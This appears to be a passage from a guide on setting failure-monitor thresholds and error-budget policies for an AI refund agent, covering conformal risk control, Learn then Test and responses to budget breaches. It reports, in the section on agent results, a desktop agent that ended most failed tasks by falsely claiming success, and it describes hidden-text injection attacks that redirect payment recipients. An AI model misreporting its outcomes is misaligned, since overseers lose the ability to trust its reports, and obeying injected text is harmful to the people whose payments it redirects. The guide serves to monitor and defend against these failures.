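The owners should choose the threshold with the fewest false stops among those that keep escaped failures within the budget. All three thresholds keep escaped failures below the budgeted 720, so on these figures the owners should stop only the runs that score 80 or more. A threshold of 30 would prevent another 576 wrong refunds, but the owners have already agreed to tolerate those, and it would delay valid refunds for 1,855 more customers.

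But the threshold of 80 keeps failures only 29 below the budget, so the choice of threshold depends on how the owners count stopped runs and how precisely they know the catch rate.

### Counting stopped runs

A stopped run, like any other handover, counts as correct if staff receive it within ten minutes. A very strict check can therefore produce a high success rate by passing work to staff. With a threshold of 30, the agent's measured success rate would be 99.2%, but staff would receive 3,024 cases a month, about two-thirds of them valid refunds.

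A second objective can track how many good runs the check stops. Suppose the owners allow it to stop at most 4% of good runs, which is 530 a month or about 18 a day. A threshold of 30 would stop almost four times that many. The limit works like any other error budget, with its own burn rate and alerts. Staff can count the good runs stopped by recording whether they changed the agent's proposed refund in each stopped run.

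A limit on false alarms is not enough by itself, because a check that never fires meets it. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains monitors to warn of agent failures and sets their thresholds to allow at most 10% false alarms. On the customer-service simulation tau2-bench, one setting caught 83.7% of failures with 8.8% false alarms. But 25 of the 48 monitors trained for various benchmarks never raised an alert in testing.

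Staff also mistakenly approve some of the wrong refunds that the check stops. The customer still gets the wrong amount, so the owners should count these as escaped failures. Suppose staff approve a fifth of the wrong refunds they receive. With a threshold of 80, that adds 92 failures, for a total of 783, which is over the budget. With a threshold of 60, it adds 138, for a total of 599.

The owners also have to say what the 5% is a percentage of. With a threshold of 80, the 691 escaped failures are 4.8% of all runs but 5.01% of the 13,807 runs that the check lets through, so the month meets the target by the first measure and narrowly misses it by the second. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) confuses two similar measures. It describes its limit for phone agents as the share of *executed* actions that are harmful, but its formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all *proposed*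 actions. If the software executes only half of the proposals, a 1% limit allows 2% of executed actions to be harmful. The refund agent's objective covers all runs, so its owners should divide by 14,400.

### How well the owners know the catch rate

The 40% catch rate is an estimate. Suppose staff graded 2,500 runs before the check went live and found 200 failures, 80 of which had a score of at least 80. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is then about 33% to 47%, so the true rate could be below the required 37.5%. At 33%, about 770 failures would escape each month.

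With a threshold of 60, the check caught 120 of the 200 failures, and the interval for its catch rate is 53% to 67%. Even at the low end, only 539 failures would escape. This leaves room for error in the estimate that 8% of runs would fail without the check. If the true rate were 9%, about 606 failures would escape at a 53% catch rate. The owners should therefore choose 60, which also meets the limit on false stops.

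They could justify a threshold of 80 with more data. If the measured catch rate stayed at 40%, they would need about 1,000 known failures to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 37.5%. At an 8% failure rate, they would have to grade about 13,000 runs to find that many.

### Methods with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control and Learn then Test are procedures for choosing a threshold from graded data. Both work with any score, but a poor one leads to more false stops.

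Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the most lenient threshold that satisfies:

(escaped failures in the sample + 1) ÷ (runs in the sample + 1) ≤ tolerated rate

The extra 1 in the numerator covers the worst case, in which the next run fails and escapes the check. With 2,500 graded runs and a tolerated rate of 5%, at most 124 failures may escape in the sample. A threshold of 80 lets 120 escape, which is within that limit.

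The method guarantees a failure rate of at most 5% only *on average* over all the samples the owners might have drawn, so any particular threshold may still be too lenient. In a test that outlined growths in images of the gut, the method had to limit the share of missed pixels to 10%. It is meant to use nearly the whole budget, and over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The share therefore probably exceeded 10% in a large minority of splits.

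*Learn then Test*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) published a year earlier, gives a stronger guarantee. The owners choose a tolerated failure rate, here 5%, and separately a tolerated risk of being wrong about it, here also 5%. They then proceed as follows:

1. For each candidate threshold, start from the assumption that more than 5% of runs are escaped failures.
2. Calculate how likely the sample would be to contain so few escaped failures if the true rate were exactly 5%.
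3. Begin with the strictest threshold and accept it if that probability is at most 5%. Move to the next and stop at the first one that fails.
4. Pick any accepted threshold.

For 2,500 runs, a threshold passes if it lets through at most 106 failures. A threshold of 30 lets through 20 and one of 60 lets through 80, so both pass. A threshold of 80 lets through 120 and fails, because a check with a true rate of exactly 5% would let through 120 or fewer 34% of the time. This procedure has at most a 5% chance of passing any threshold with a true rate above 5%.

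Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that users may pick whichever accepted threshold does best on another measure, even when they measure it on the same data. The refund agent's owners can therefore choose 60, the accepted threshold with the fewest false stops.

The method can also enforce both limits at once, so that a threshold passes only if the sample gives enough evidence for each. Starting with the strictest setting no longer works, because a threshold of 30 stops far too many good runs and the procedure would end there. The owners can instead test all three thresholds separately and divide the 5% risk among them, which leaves 1.7% for each. Only the threshold of 60 passes. Its weaker result is on false stops, with 69 of the 2,300 good runs stopped. A check that really stopped 4% of good runs would stop 69 or fewer only about 0.7% of the time, which is below the 1.7% allowed. *Failure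 Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses the method this way for robots, with one limit on false alarms and another on failures that the monitor doesn't flag in time.

Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter threshold never increase the measured loss. Escaped failures as a share of all runs meet this requirement, but the failure rate among *released* runs may not, because it rises if a stricter check removes mostly good runs. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a remedy from the original paper, which is to assign each threshold the worst loss found at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but may make the check stricter than necessary. Learn then Test doesn't need this correction.

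### When the inputs change

Both guarantees assume that future runs resemble the graded ones. Conformal risk control requires the graded runs and the next run to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Learn then Test requires them to be independent draws from the same source. A new model, a product recall or a revised refund policy can break either assumption, and the formulas do not detect this.

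A threshold calibrated on one set of data can miss its target on another, by an amount that varies. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated thresholds for language models on one dataset and applied them to another. The failure rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) set an alarm for robot controllers to fire on 10% of decisions, but it fired on 39% in a different set of tasks.

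Using a check can also change its inputs. In the robot study, the alarm fired on 15.6% of decisions when the controller ran normally, but on 33.3% when the controller reacted to the alarms, because its reactions led to new situations. Something similar could happen with the refund agent if it receives the reason a run was stopped and tries again with different wording. In that case, the owners should recalibrate the check on runs made with it switched on.

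If only the mix of requests changes, the owners can reweight the old data. Suppose long conversations made up 20% of the graded runs and now make up 40% of all runs. The owners would count each long conversation in the sample twice and each short one 0.75 times before choosing the threshold. Feng and colleagues propose such weights for phone agents whose users switch to different apps. The method assumes that long conversations still fail as often as before and get similar scores. A new model can change both, so the owners would need to grade new runs.

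### Results for agents and language models

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) applied Learn then Test to an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 benchmark tasks and ended 64 of those by claiming success. Their monitor keeps a running score of signs of trouble, such as unusual steps, long outputs and phrases like "going in circles", without calling another language model. They calibrated it on successful runs only, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

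The last two columns apply their measured rates to the refund agent, whose failures could of course be easier or harder to spot.

| False-alarm limit | Measured false alarms | Failures caught | Refund agent: escaped failures | Refund agent: false stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 827 | 318 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 665 | 874 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 454 | 2,106 |

None of these settings meets both of the owners' limits. The first lets through more than 720 failures, and the others stop more than 530 good runs. If no threshold works, the owners need a better score or a better agent, or they have to relax one of the limits openly.

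The response to an alarm matters as much as the threshold. When Kumar and colleagues stopped the agent at each alarm, with false alarms at 10%, its success rate fell from 80.3% to 72.3% because the alarms ended runs that would have succeeded. They then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, step in instead, with the 20% limit on false alarms. This made 23 failing runs succeed but caused eight of the 46 good runs that had triggered an alarm to fail, so the success rate rose to 84.5%. The threshold did not stay reliable when they replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one, and the false-alarm rate tripled.

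Other researchers limit the failure rate among released outputs. Kotte shows that any method must then hold back at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of all outputs, where μ is the share that would fail without a check and α is the limit. For the refund agent, this is (8% − 5%) ÷ 95% = 3.2%, or 455 runs a month, even with a perfect score. In tests with older open-weight models, three versions of conformal risk control found an acceptable threshold in only 51, 72 and 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, mainly because the models failed far more often than the limits allowed.

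Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of its assistant's released answers to fail a rule-based test. After each answer, their method updates the evidence for every candidate threshold, using the betting approach of anytime-valid tests, and switches to the most lenient threshold that has enough evidence. On eight specialist benchmarks, with limits from 5% to 25%, the method released 29% to 72% of answers and stayed within the limit every time. Conformal risk control released no answers on six of the benchmarks, and Learn then Test released none on three.

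The new method is very cautious. On one set of medical questions, 31.5% of answers were wrong and the limit was 20%. By Kotte's formula, a perfect score would have held back 14% of answers, while the new method held back 61%. Khosravi and Huo also reordered two benchmarks into 16 deliberately difficult sequences and repeated each one ten times. Learn then Test exceeded the limit in 40 of the 160 trials and the new method in none, but the new method released no answers in nine of the 16 sequences. The new method also needs a program that grades every answer correctly and immediately, which is possible for only part of a refund.

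A check can meet an overall limit on failures and still fail often in a small category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks in which hidden text tries to change part of an agent's instruction to another program, such as the recipient of a payment. Recipients and similar targets made up about 12% of the fields in these instructions, so a 1% limit on all fields could allow attackers to change about 8% of the targets. In one benchmark, a check with an overall limit of 10% let through harmful changes in only 2.9% of fields, but these included every target that an attacker had altered.

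Rahman and colleagues give each kind of field its own failure-rate limit and threshold. In tests with six models and a 1% limit for targets, the failure rate for targets stayed at or below 0.3%. But the check became much more restrictive, and the agents' usefulness score fell to between 9% and 15%, compared with 24% to 34% for one single-threshold method.

Separate limits also need separate data. Because of the extra 1 in its formula, conformal risk control can't support a limit below 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) with *n* examples. The refund agent may send at most five of its 14,400 monthly refunds to the wrong person, or one in 2,880. To set a threshold for that limit, the owners would need at least 2,879 graded runs with no escaped failures of this kind. Learn then Test would need about 8,600 runs.

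### Choosing the cheapest threshold

Decision theory sets the threshold from costs and needs no failure target. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that if acting correctly costs nothing, the cheapest policy is to hand a case to a person whenever the probability of being right is below:

1 − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of a failure)

A wrong refund costs the shop $25. Suppose a stopped run costs $2, which covers two minutes of staff time and an allowance for the customer's wait. The limit is then 1 − 2 ÷ 25 = 92%, so the software should stop every run with a failure risk above 8%.

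The next table gives the monthly cost of failures and stops at each setting, assuming staff decide the stopped cases correctly. Without a check, the failures would cost $28,800.

| Stop runs that score | If a stop costs $2 | If a stop costs $6 | If a stop costs $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | $18,500 | $20,800 | $26,200 |
| 60 or more | $13,700 | $18,100 | $27,800 |
| 30 or more | $8,900 | $21,000 | $48,200 |

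At $2 a stop, a threshold of 30 is the cheapest, even though it breaks the limit on false stops and prevents far more failures than the budget requires. The two approaches give different thresholds because preventing failures beyond the target has no value under the budget. If the owners trust their cost figures, both limits are wrong, and they should raise the 95% target and allow more false stops. At $6 a stop, both approaches give a threshold of 60. If a stop cost more than a failure, the cheapest policy would be to have no check, which would exceed the budget. The owners might still keep the budget because of a promise to customers, or because they doubt that $25 covers the loss of trust.

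The approaches also respond differently when the agent changes. If its unchecked failure rate fell to 5%, the agent would stay within the budget without the check, but stopping the riskiest runs would still save money. If the rate rose to 12%, the check would have to catch 58% of failures to stay within the budget, and a threshold of 60 would catch barely enough. The cost rule would still stop runs with a failure risk above 8%, however many there were.

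When refunds vary in size, basing the threshold on costs works better than using an error budget, which counts every failure equally. If a stop costs $2, stopping a refund with $200 at stake is worthwhile when the risk of losing that money exceeds 1%, but with $5 at stake the risk must exceed 40%. *The CASE Framework* similarly recommends stricter checks for riskier and less familiar tasks. The owners can combine the two approaches by varying the threshold with the amount at stake, then confirming that the total number of escaped failures stays below 720.

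The cost rule's main weakness is that it needs true probabilities, whereas the budget rule needs only a score that ranks bad runs above good ones. If the software overstates the agent's chance of being right by five points, a 92% limit accepts runs with only an 87% chance, and too many bad runs get through. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives an upper bound on the loss from such errors. Halving the bound takes four times as many labelled examples, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of observations the agent makes before it decides.

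Owners should measure an agent's own threshold for escalating before relying on it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate to a person. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. Newer models have since overtaken both, but neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. Telling GPT-5-mini the penalty for errors and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%.

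### Several checks in sequence

Teams often add a second check after the first. If either check can stop a run, their false stops add up, but the second check helps only with failures the first misses. The next table compares one check with two in sequence. In the rows with shared misses, both checks miss the same failures but stop different good runs.

| Checks on the refund agent | Escaped failures | False stops |
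|---|---|---|
| One, threshold 60 | 461 | 397 |
| Two, threshold 80, independent errors | 415 | 264 |
| Two, threshold 80, shared misses | 691 | 265 |
| Two, threshold 60, independent errors | 184 | 783 |
| Two, threshold 60, shared misses | 461 | 795 |

Two lenient checks can miss fewer failures and cause fewer false stops than one moderate check, provided they make different mistakes. If both miss the same failures, the second check only adds false stops.

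Checks, like judges, tend to miss the same failures when they rely on the same evidence or the same underlying model. The monitor from Kumar and colleagues detected 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It detected none in media-player and document tasks, where failed runs were mostly short and uneventful. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan perfectly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about style. A second monitor of the agent's behaviour would probably have missed that too, but comparing the document with the user's request might have caught it. In the same system, a separate check that ran before the agent took any action refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones.

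The owners can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same 200 known failures. If each catches 80 and their errors are independent, together they should catch about 128. If together they catch only 95, about 605 failures would escape each month. The budget applies to this combined result, so the owners should choose the two thresholds together. Learn then Test allows this because each candidate can be a pair of thresholds.

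False stops on individual steps add up over a run just as step failures do. A check that wrongly stops 1% of good steps would stop 18% of good 20-step runs if its errors were independent. To stay within the 4% limit, it could wrongly stop only about 0.2% of steps. A guarantee about missed errors doesn't limit false stops. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) limits the chance of an error anywhere in a sequence of steps, but warns that this differs from how often the agent would call for help, which the paper doesn't calculate.

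### Recording the choice

The owners should write down how they chose the threshold, so that anyone who wants to change it later can check the reasoning.

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Targets | At most 720 escaped failures and 530 false stops in 30 days |
| Threshold | Stop runs that score 60 or more and send them to staff |
| Data | 2,500 runs from October 2026, graded by staff who couldn't see the score; 200 had failed |
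| Expected escaped failures | 461 a month (about 380 to 540) |
| Expected false stops | 397 a month (about 305 to 490) |
| Counting rule | A wrong refund that staff approve counts as an escaped failure |
| Owner | The head of customer support |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, prompt, refund policy or check changes |

The expected counts make the record testable. Staff see every stopped run, so they would notice within a month if there were 600 false stops instead of about 400. Escaped failures are harder to verify because the owners can only estimate them from a graded sample. With 1,000 graded runs, the monthly estimate is uncertain by about 150 either way.

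The record should also include results for the thresholds the owners rejected. If the support team asks for a threshold of 80 during a busy week, the owner can see that it would prevent about 265 false stops a month, but that the number of escaped failures could reach 770.

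## What should happen when the budget is spent or left unused?

The record for the refund agent's check includes a review date, but failures could use up the month's budget of 720 long before then. The owners should agree in advance what to do if that happens, and what to do if much of the budget is left. Reliability engineers call this agreement an error budget policy.

### Google's example policy

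*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a policy for an invented mobile game whose developers release new server code every day. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority problems, until the game is back within its objective. The policy targets changes because they cause roughly 70% of the outages.

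During a freeze, the developers must work on reliability if their own bug or procedural error caused the miss. They may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network fault or a load test. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a written review with at least one top-priority fix. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation or the response.

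Google wants the product managers, the developers and the engineers who run the service to approve a policy. Each group can argue that the objective is wrong, for example because meeting it would take too much work. For the refund agent, the three groups would be the head of customer support, the developers and the staff who review stopped refunds. The review staff need a say because most of the possible responses give them more work.

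Google warns that without a policy, an objective is just another number in a report. If the budget runs out and there is no policy, a developer with a feature due on Friday has a strong incentive to argue that this month is an exception, and nobody can cite an agreed rule in reply. Teams can agree on a rule more easily before they know whose feature it will delay.

Accounts of how such policies work in practice are scarce. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) uses a real Google team's policy, but the incidents are hypothetical.

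### Matching the response to the cause

A release freeze prevents faults that the owners would have introduced themselves, but it doesn't help when the provider changes the model or customers start asking for something else. Microsoft's tutorial *Agent Reliability Engineering* lists model updates that silently change an agent's decisions among the problems that distinguish agents from ordinary services. An agent's policy therefore needs responses besides a freeze.

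| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| The owners changed the prompt, model or a tool | Revert the last change |
| The provider changed the model | Switch to an older version or a tested backup, and tighten the check until then |
| Customers are sending a new kind of request | Send those requests to staff until the agent can handle them |
| The check misses failures it used to catch | Lower its threshold, then recalibrate it |
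| A few failures cause most of the loss | Narrow permissions, for example by reducing the $200 refund limit |
| Nobody knows yet | Send more runs to staff while someone investigates |

Google describes two views of what a team should do when another team's service caused the miss. Some engineers would keep releasing because their own system wasn't at fault. Others would freeze releases anyway to avoid adding more failures, which Google thinks is better for users. The refund agent's owners could freeze optional changes for the same reason, but they would still need one of the responses above to reduce the failure rate.

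### A month in which the budget runs out

Suppose the check stops runs that score 60 or more and misses about 15 wrong refunds a day. At the start of day 8, a supplier recalls a kettle. Recall claims now make up a quarter of the agent's 480 daily runs, and the shop owes these customers a full refund however old the order is. The agent's copy of the refund policy lacks this rule, so the agent gets half of the recall claims wrong. The check uses the same copy and catches only a fifth of these mistakes.

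About 60 wrong refunds a day now get past the checks. The automatic grader also relies on the old policy, so the machine-graded failure rate hardly moves and no alert fires. On day 18, staff finish auditing a weekly sample and find 28 failures in 230 runs. They recheck every recall claim and work out that the month's total passed 720 that morning.

The next table compares three responses. It assumes that a threshold of 30 would catch half of the recall mistakes.

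| Response from day 19 | Escaped failures a day | Good runs sent to staff a day |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze releases | 60 | 12 |
| Lower the threshold to 30 for all runs | 33 | 59 |
| Send all recall claims to staff | 12 | 70 |

The owners choose the third response, which takes staff about four hours a day. They add the recall rule to the policy copy and test the agent on claims that staff have already decided. On day 23 the agent resumes handling recall claims, and escaped failures return to about 15 a day.

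The month ends with 931 wrong refunds, so 93.5% of runs were correct. A release freeze alone would have resulted in about 1,476 wrong refunds. There were also 608 false stops, above the limit of 530, because staff received 240 recall claims that the agent would have got right. The owners miss both targets, but the extra false stops last only four days.

Copying Thurgood's freeze exactly could have made things worse. It covers data changes, so it would have blocked the new recall rule unless someone gave that rule top priority. With a rolling 30-day window, the freeze would also have lasted until day 42, almost three weeks after the repair, because the bad days would still have counted. The owners could instead end a freeze once they have fixed the cause and a new audit confirms the fix.

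### Tying autonomy to the remaining budget

In *The CASE Framework*, published in August 2026, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron propose a continuous response. An agent would gain or lose autonomy as its remaining budget changed. They give two equations:

B = (1 − SLO) × N

a(t) = g(B_remaining(t))

The first formula is the usual error budget, with N as the number of decisions. In the second, a(t) is the agent's autonomy at time t, and g is any function that never decreases as the remaining budget grows. The owners would widen the agent's scope while plenty of the budget remains, shift work towards human review as the budget shrinks, and stop widening the scope when it runs out.

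The proposal leaves the choice of g to the owners, and the obvious choices can work badly. Suppose the refund agent may pay up to $200 without approval while at least half of the month's budget remains, and up to $50 after that. In a normal month with 461 escaped failures, it would drop to the lower limit on day 24, even though it was beating its target, and return to the higher one on the first of the next month. A rolling window avoids this monthly jump, but the agent would then usually have about 36% of its budget left, so the owners would have to set the cut-off below that for the agent to get the higher limit.

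Telukunta and colleagues don't test whether an agent fails less when its autonomy is tied to its error budget. Their three studies classify 62 incidents, 22 tools and 35 company deployments. They write that they have run mechanisms for all of the framework's principles at large companies, but they report no results for budget-linked autonomy. They place it at the highest of their five maturity levels, and all 35 deployments scored at the lowest.

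Google uses the budget more cautiously. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, every action an AI agent proposes on Google's production systems goes through a risk assessment. The state of the error budget is one input, alongside ongoing deployments, active incidents and the time of day.

### What Microsoft's Agent SRE does

Microsoft publishes *Agent SRE* as a public preview. It belongs to a larger open-source toolkit for controlling agents, which Microsoft (2026) announced in April.

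Microsoft's draft specification, *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), lists four possible actions for a spent budget. The software can send an alert, halt deployments, slow the agent's requests or open a circuit breaker, which rejects all calls to the agent until a person resets it. By default, it only sends an alert. None of the four actions tightens a check or narrows permissions. However, *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a response closer to the CASE proposal. If more than 1% of an agent's actions break policy, the system restricts what the agent can do until it recovers.

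The specification's budget arithmetic is wrong. In one example, the target is 99.5% and one of ten events fails. The specification treats the budget as exhausted because it compares the number of failures, 1, with the tolerated share of failures, 0.005. The count also never falls when old failures leave the window. By this method, the refund agent would exhaust its budget with its first wrong refund instead of its 720th, and the budget would never recover. In another example, 5% of events fail against the same target. The burn rate should be 10, but the specification gives about 26 million because it divides the tolerated failure rate by the number of seconds in 30 days.

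The released code may behave differently. Sample output in Microsoft's tutorial lists five failures against the same 0.5% budget but shows the budget as not exhausted. A team should test the installed version with known numbers before letting it stop an agent.

Owners also have to supply their own judgments of whether a run was good. The tutorial's sample pipeline records a run as good if it finishes without a software error, so it would count failures that raise no error as successes.

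The package can also release new versions in stages and roll them back automatically. In its sample configuration, a new version spends an hour in preview, then gets 5% of real traffic for two hours, 25% for four hours, and finally all of it. The package reverts the release if the burn rate exceeds 5. For the refund agent, the two partial stages would cover about 22 runs, far too few to tell a good version from a moderately bad one.

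### Why automatic adjustment can oscillate

If software tightens a check when failures are high and loosens it when they are low, the check's strictness can swing back and forth indefinitely. Suppose 10% of the refund agent's runs would fail without a check. The agent makes 3,360 runs a week, so the weekly budget is 168 failures. Every Monday, the software makes the threshold one step stricter if failures exceeded 168 and one step looser otherwise. Grading takes a week, so the latest results are always from the week before last.

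| Week | Threshold | Escaped failures | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 202 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 202 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 134 | 91 |
| 4 | 30 | 34 | 454 |
| 5 | 60 | 134 | 91 |

In week 6 the threshold returns to 80 and the cycle starts again. On average, 141 failures escape and 139 good runs are stopped each week. A constant threshold of 60 would reduce these to 134 and 91.

The software overshoots in week 4 because it is still using results from week 2, which don't yet show the effect of its first change. One remedy is to wait after each change until results from the new setting arrive. Waiting alone leaves the threshold alternating between 80 and 60 every two weeks. Another remedy is a dead band, a range of results in which the software changes nothing, such as a failure rate between 3% and 5%. A dead band alone produces a six-week cycle that still reaches 30. With both remedies,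 the threshold moves to 60 in week 3 and stays there.

These calculations assume exact failure counts. If staff grade a random sample of 230 runs a week, an agent with a steady 4% failure rate will appear outside the dead band in about 40% of weeks. If they grade 1,000 runs a month, that happens in about one month in ten, so the owners should adjust the threshold at most once a month, except in an emergency.

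Human sign-off helps most when the software proposes loosening the check. Tightening may be urgent in the middle of the night, but loosening can nearly always wait until someone has found out why failures fell. If nobody reviews these proposals, the check can only become stricter. The limit of 530 false stops a month reduces that risk, because exceeding it obliges someone to review the threshold.

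### Using an unspent budget

In an ordinary month, the refund agent has 259 failures left in its budget. The owners should first check that the surplus is real, because during the recall the machine-graded rate looked healthy for ten days while the budget was running out.

Google bases the next step on customer satisfaction and toil (repetitive manual work). If a service meets its objective with little toil and happy customers, its team can release changes faster. If customers are unhappy even though the service meets its objective, the team should tighten the objective. If customers are happy but the team is busy with false alarms, Google suggests making the alerts less sensitive.

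In the last case, the refund agent's owners would loosen the check if staff spend much of their time releasing valid refunds. The available data don't support a threshold of 80, so the owners would need to choose an intermediate setting or grade more runs.

They could also use the surplus to try a new model. Suppose they give it 1,000 runs and 10% end in escaped failures, compared with the usual 3.2%. The trial adds 68 failures, which fits easily within the budget. If the rate were 50%, it would add 468, so the owners need a rule for stopping the trial early.

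If the surplus lasts for several months, the refund agent's owners could raise the target. Google suggests an *aspirational* objective for a team that wants a stricter target but can't meet it yet. The owners could track a 97% target alongside the official 95% without attaching consequences to the 97%.

They don't have to use the surplus. Another 259 wrong refunds would cost the shop about $6,500 at $25 each, so a looser check or a trial has to be worth the wrong refunds it causes.

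### How people can game the objective

A policy with real consequences gives people a reason to improve the measured number instead of the agent. Thurgood says the policy isn't meant to punish teams for missing objectives, which should reduce the temptation. Under the policy, the team must work on reliability if mislabelled errors hid a missed objective, but may carry on with features if those errors used up budget without affecting any users.

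The month of the recall ended at 93.5%, but the owners could have reported it as a success in several ways.

| Change | Reported result | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel 223 wrong refunds as cancelled by the customer | 95.0% | Regrade a random sample of cancelled runs |
| Exclude recall claims from days 8 to 18 as unusual | 96.9% | Report the number and failure rate of excluded runs |
| Lower the target to 93% after the breach | 93.5%, now a pass | Judge each month by the target in force when it began |

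The first audit can be small. If two in five "cancelled" runs were really wrong refunds, regrading ten of them would have less than a 1% chance of missing the problem. Someone outside the team should choose the sample and grade it without seeing the original labels.

Exclusions are harder to judge because some are legitimate, such as test runs. The owners can require approval from outside the team for new exclusions and apply them only to future months. The recall claims would then have counted, which is right because the affected customers were real. The agent could also avoid hard tasks by handing them to staff, but the owners would see a drop in the share of runs it finishes by itself.

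Lowering a target can be legitimate too. Google recommends it when a service misses its objective but customers are satisfied, and its Bigtable team temporarily lowered a target. The refund agent's owners could do the same if they recorded the reason, had the same three parties approve the change and applied the new target only from the following month. The breach would still count, and its cause would still have to be reviewed.
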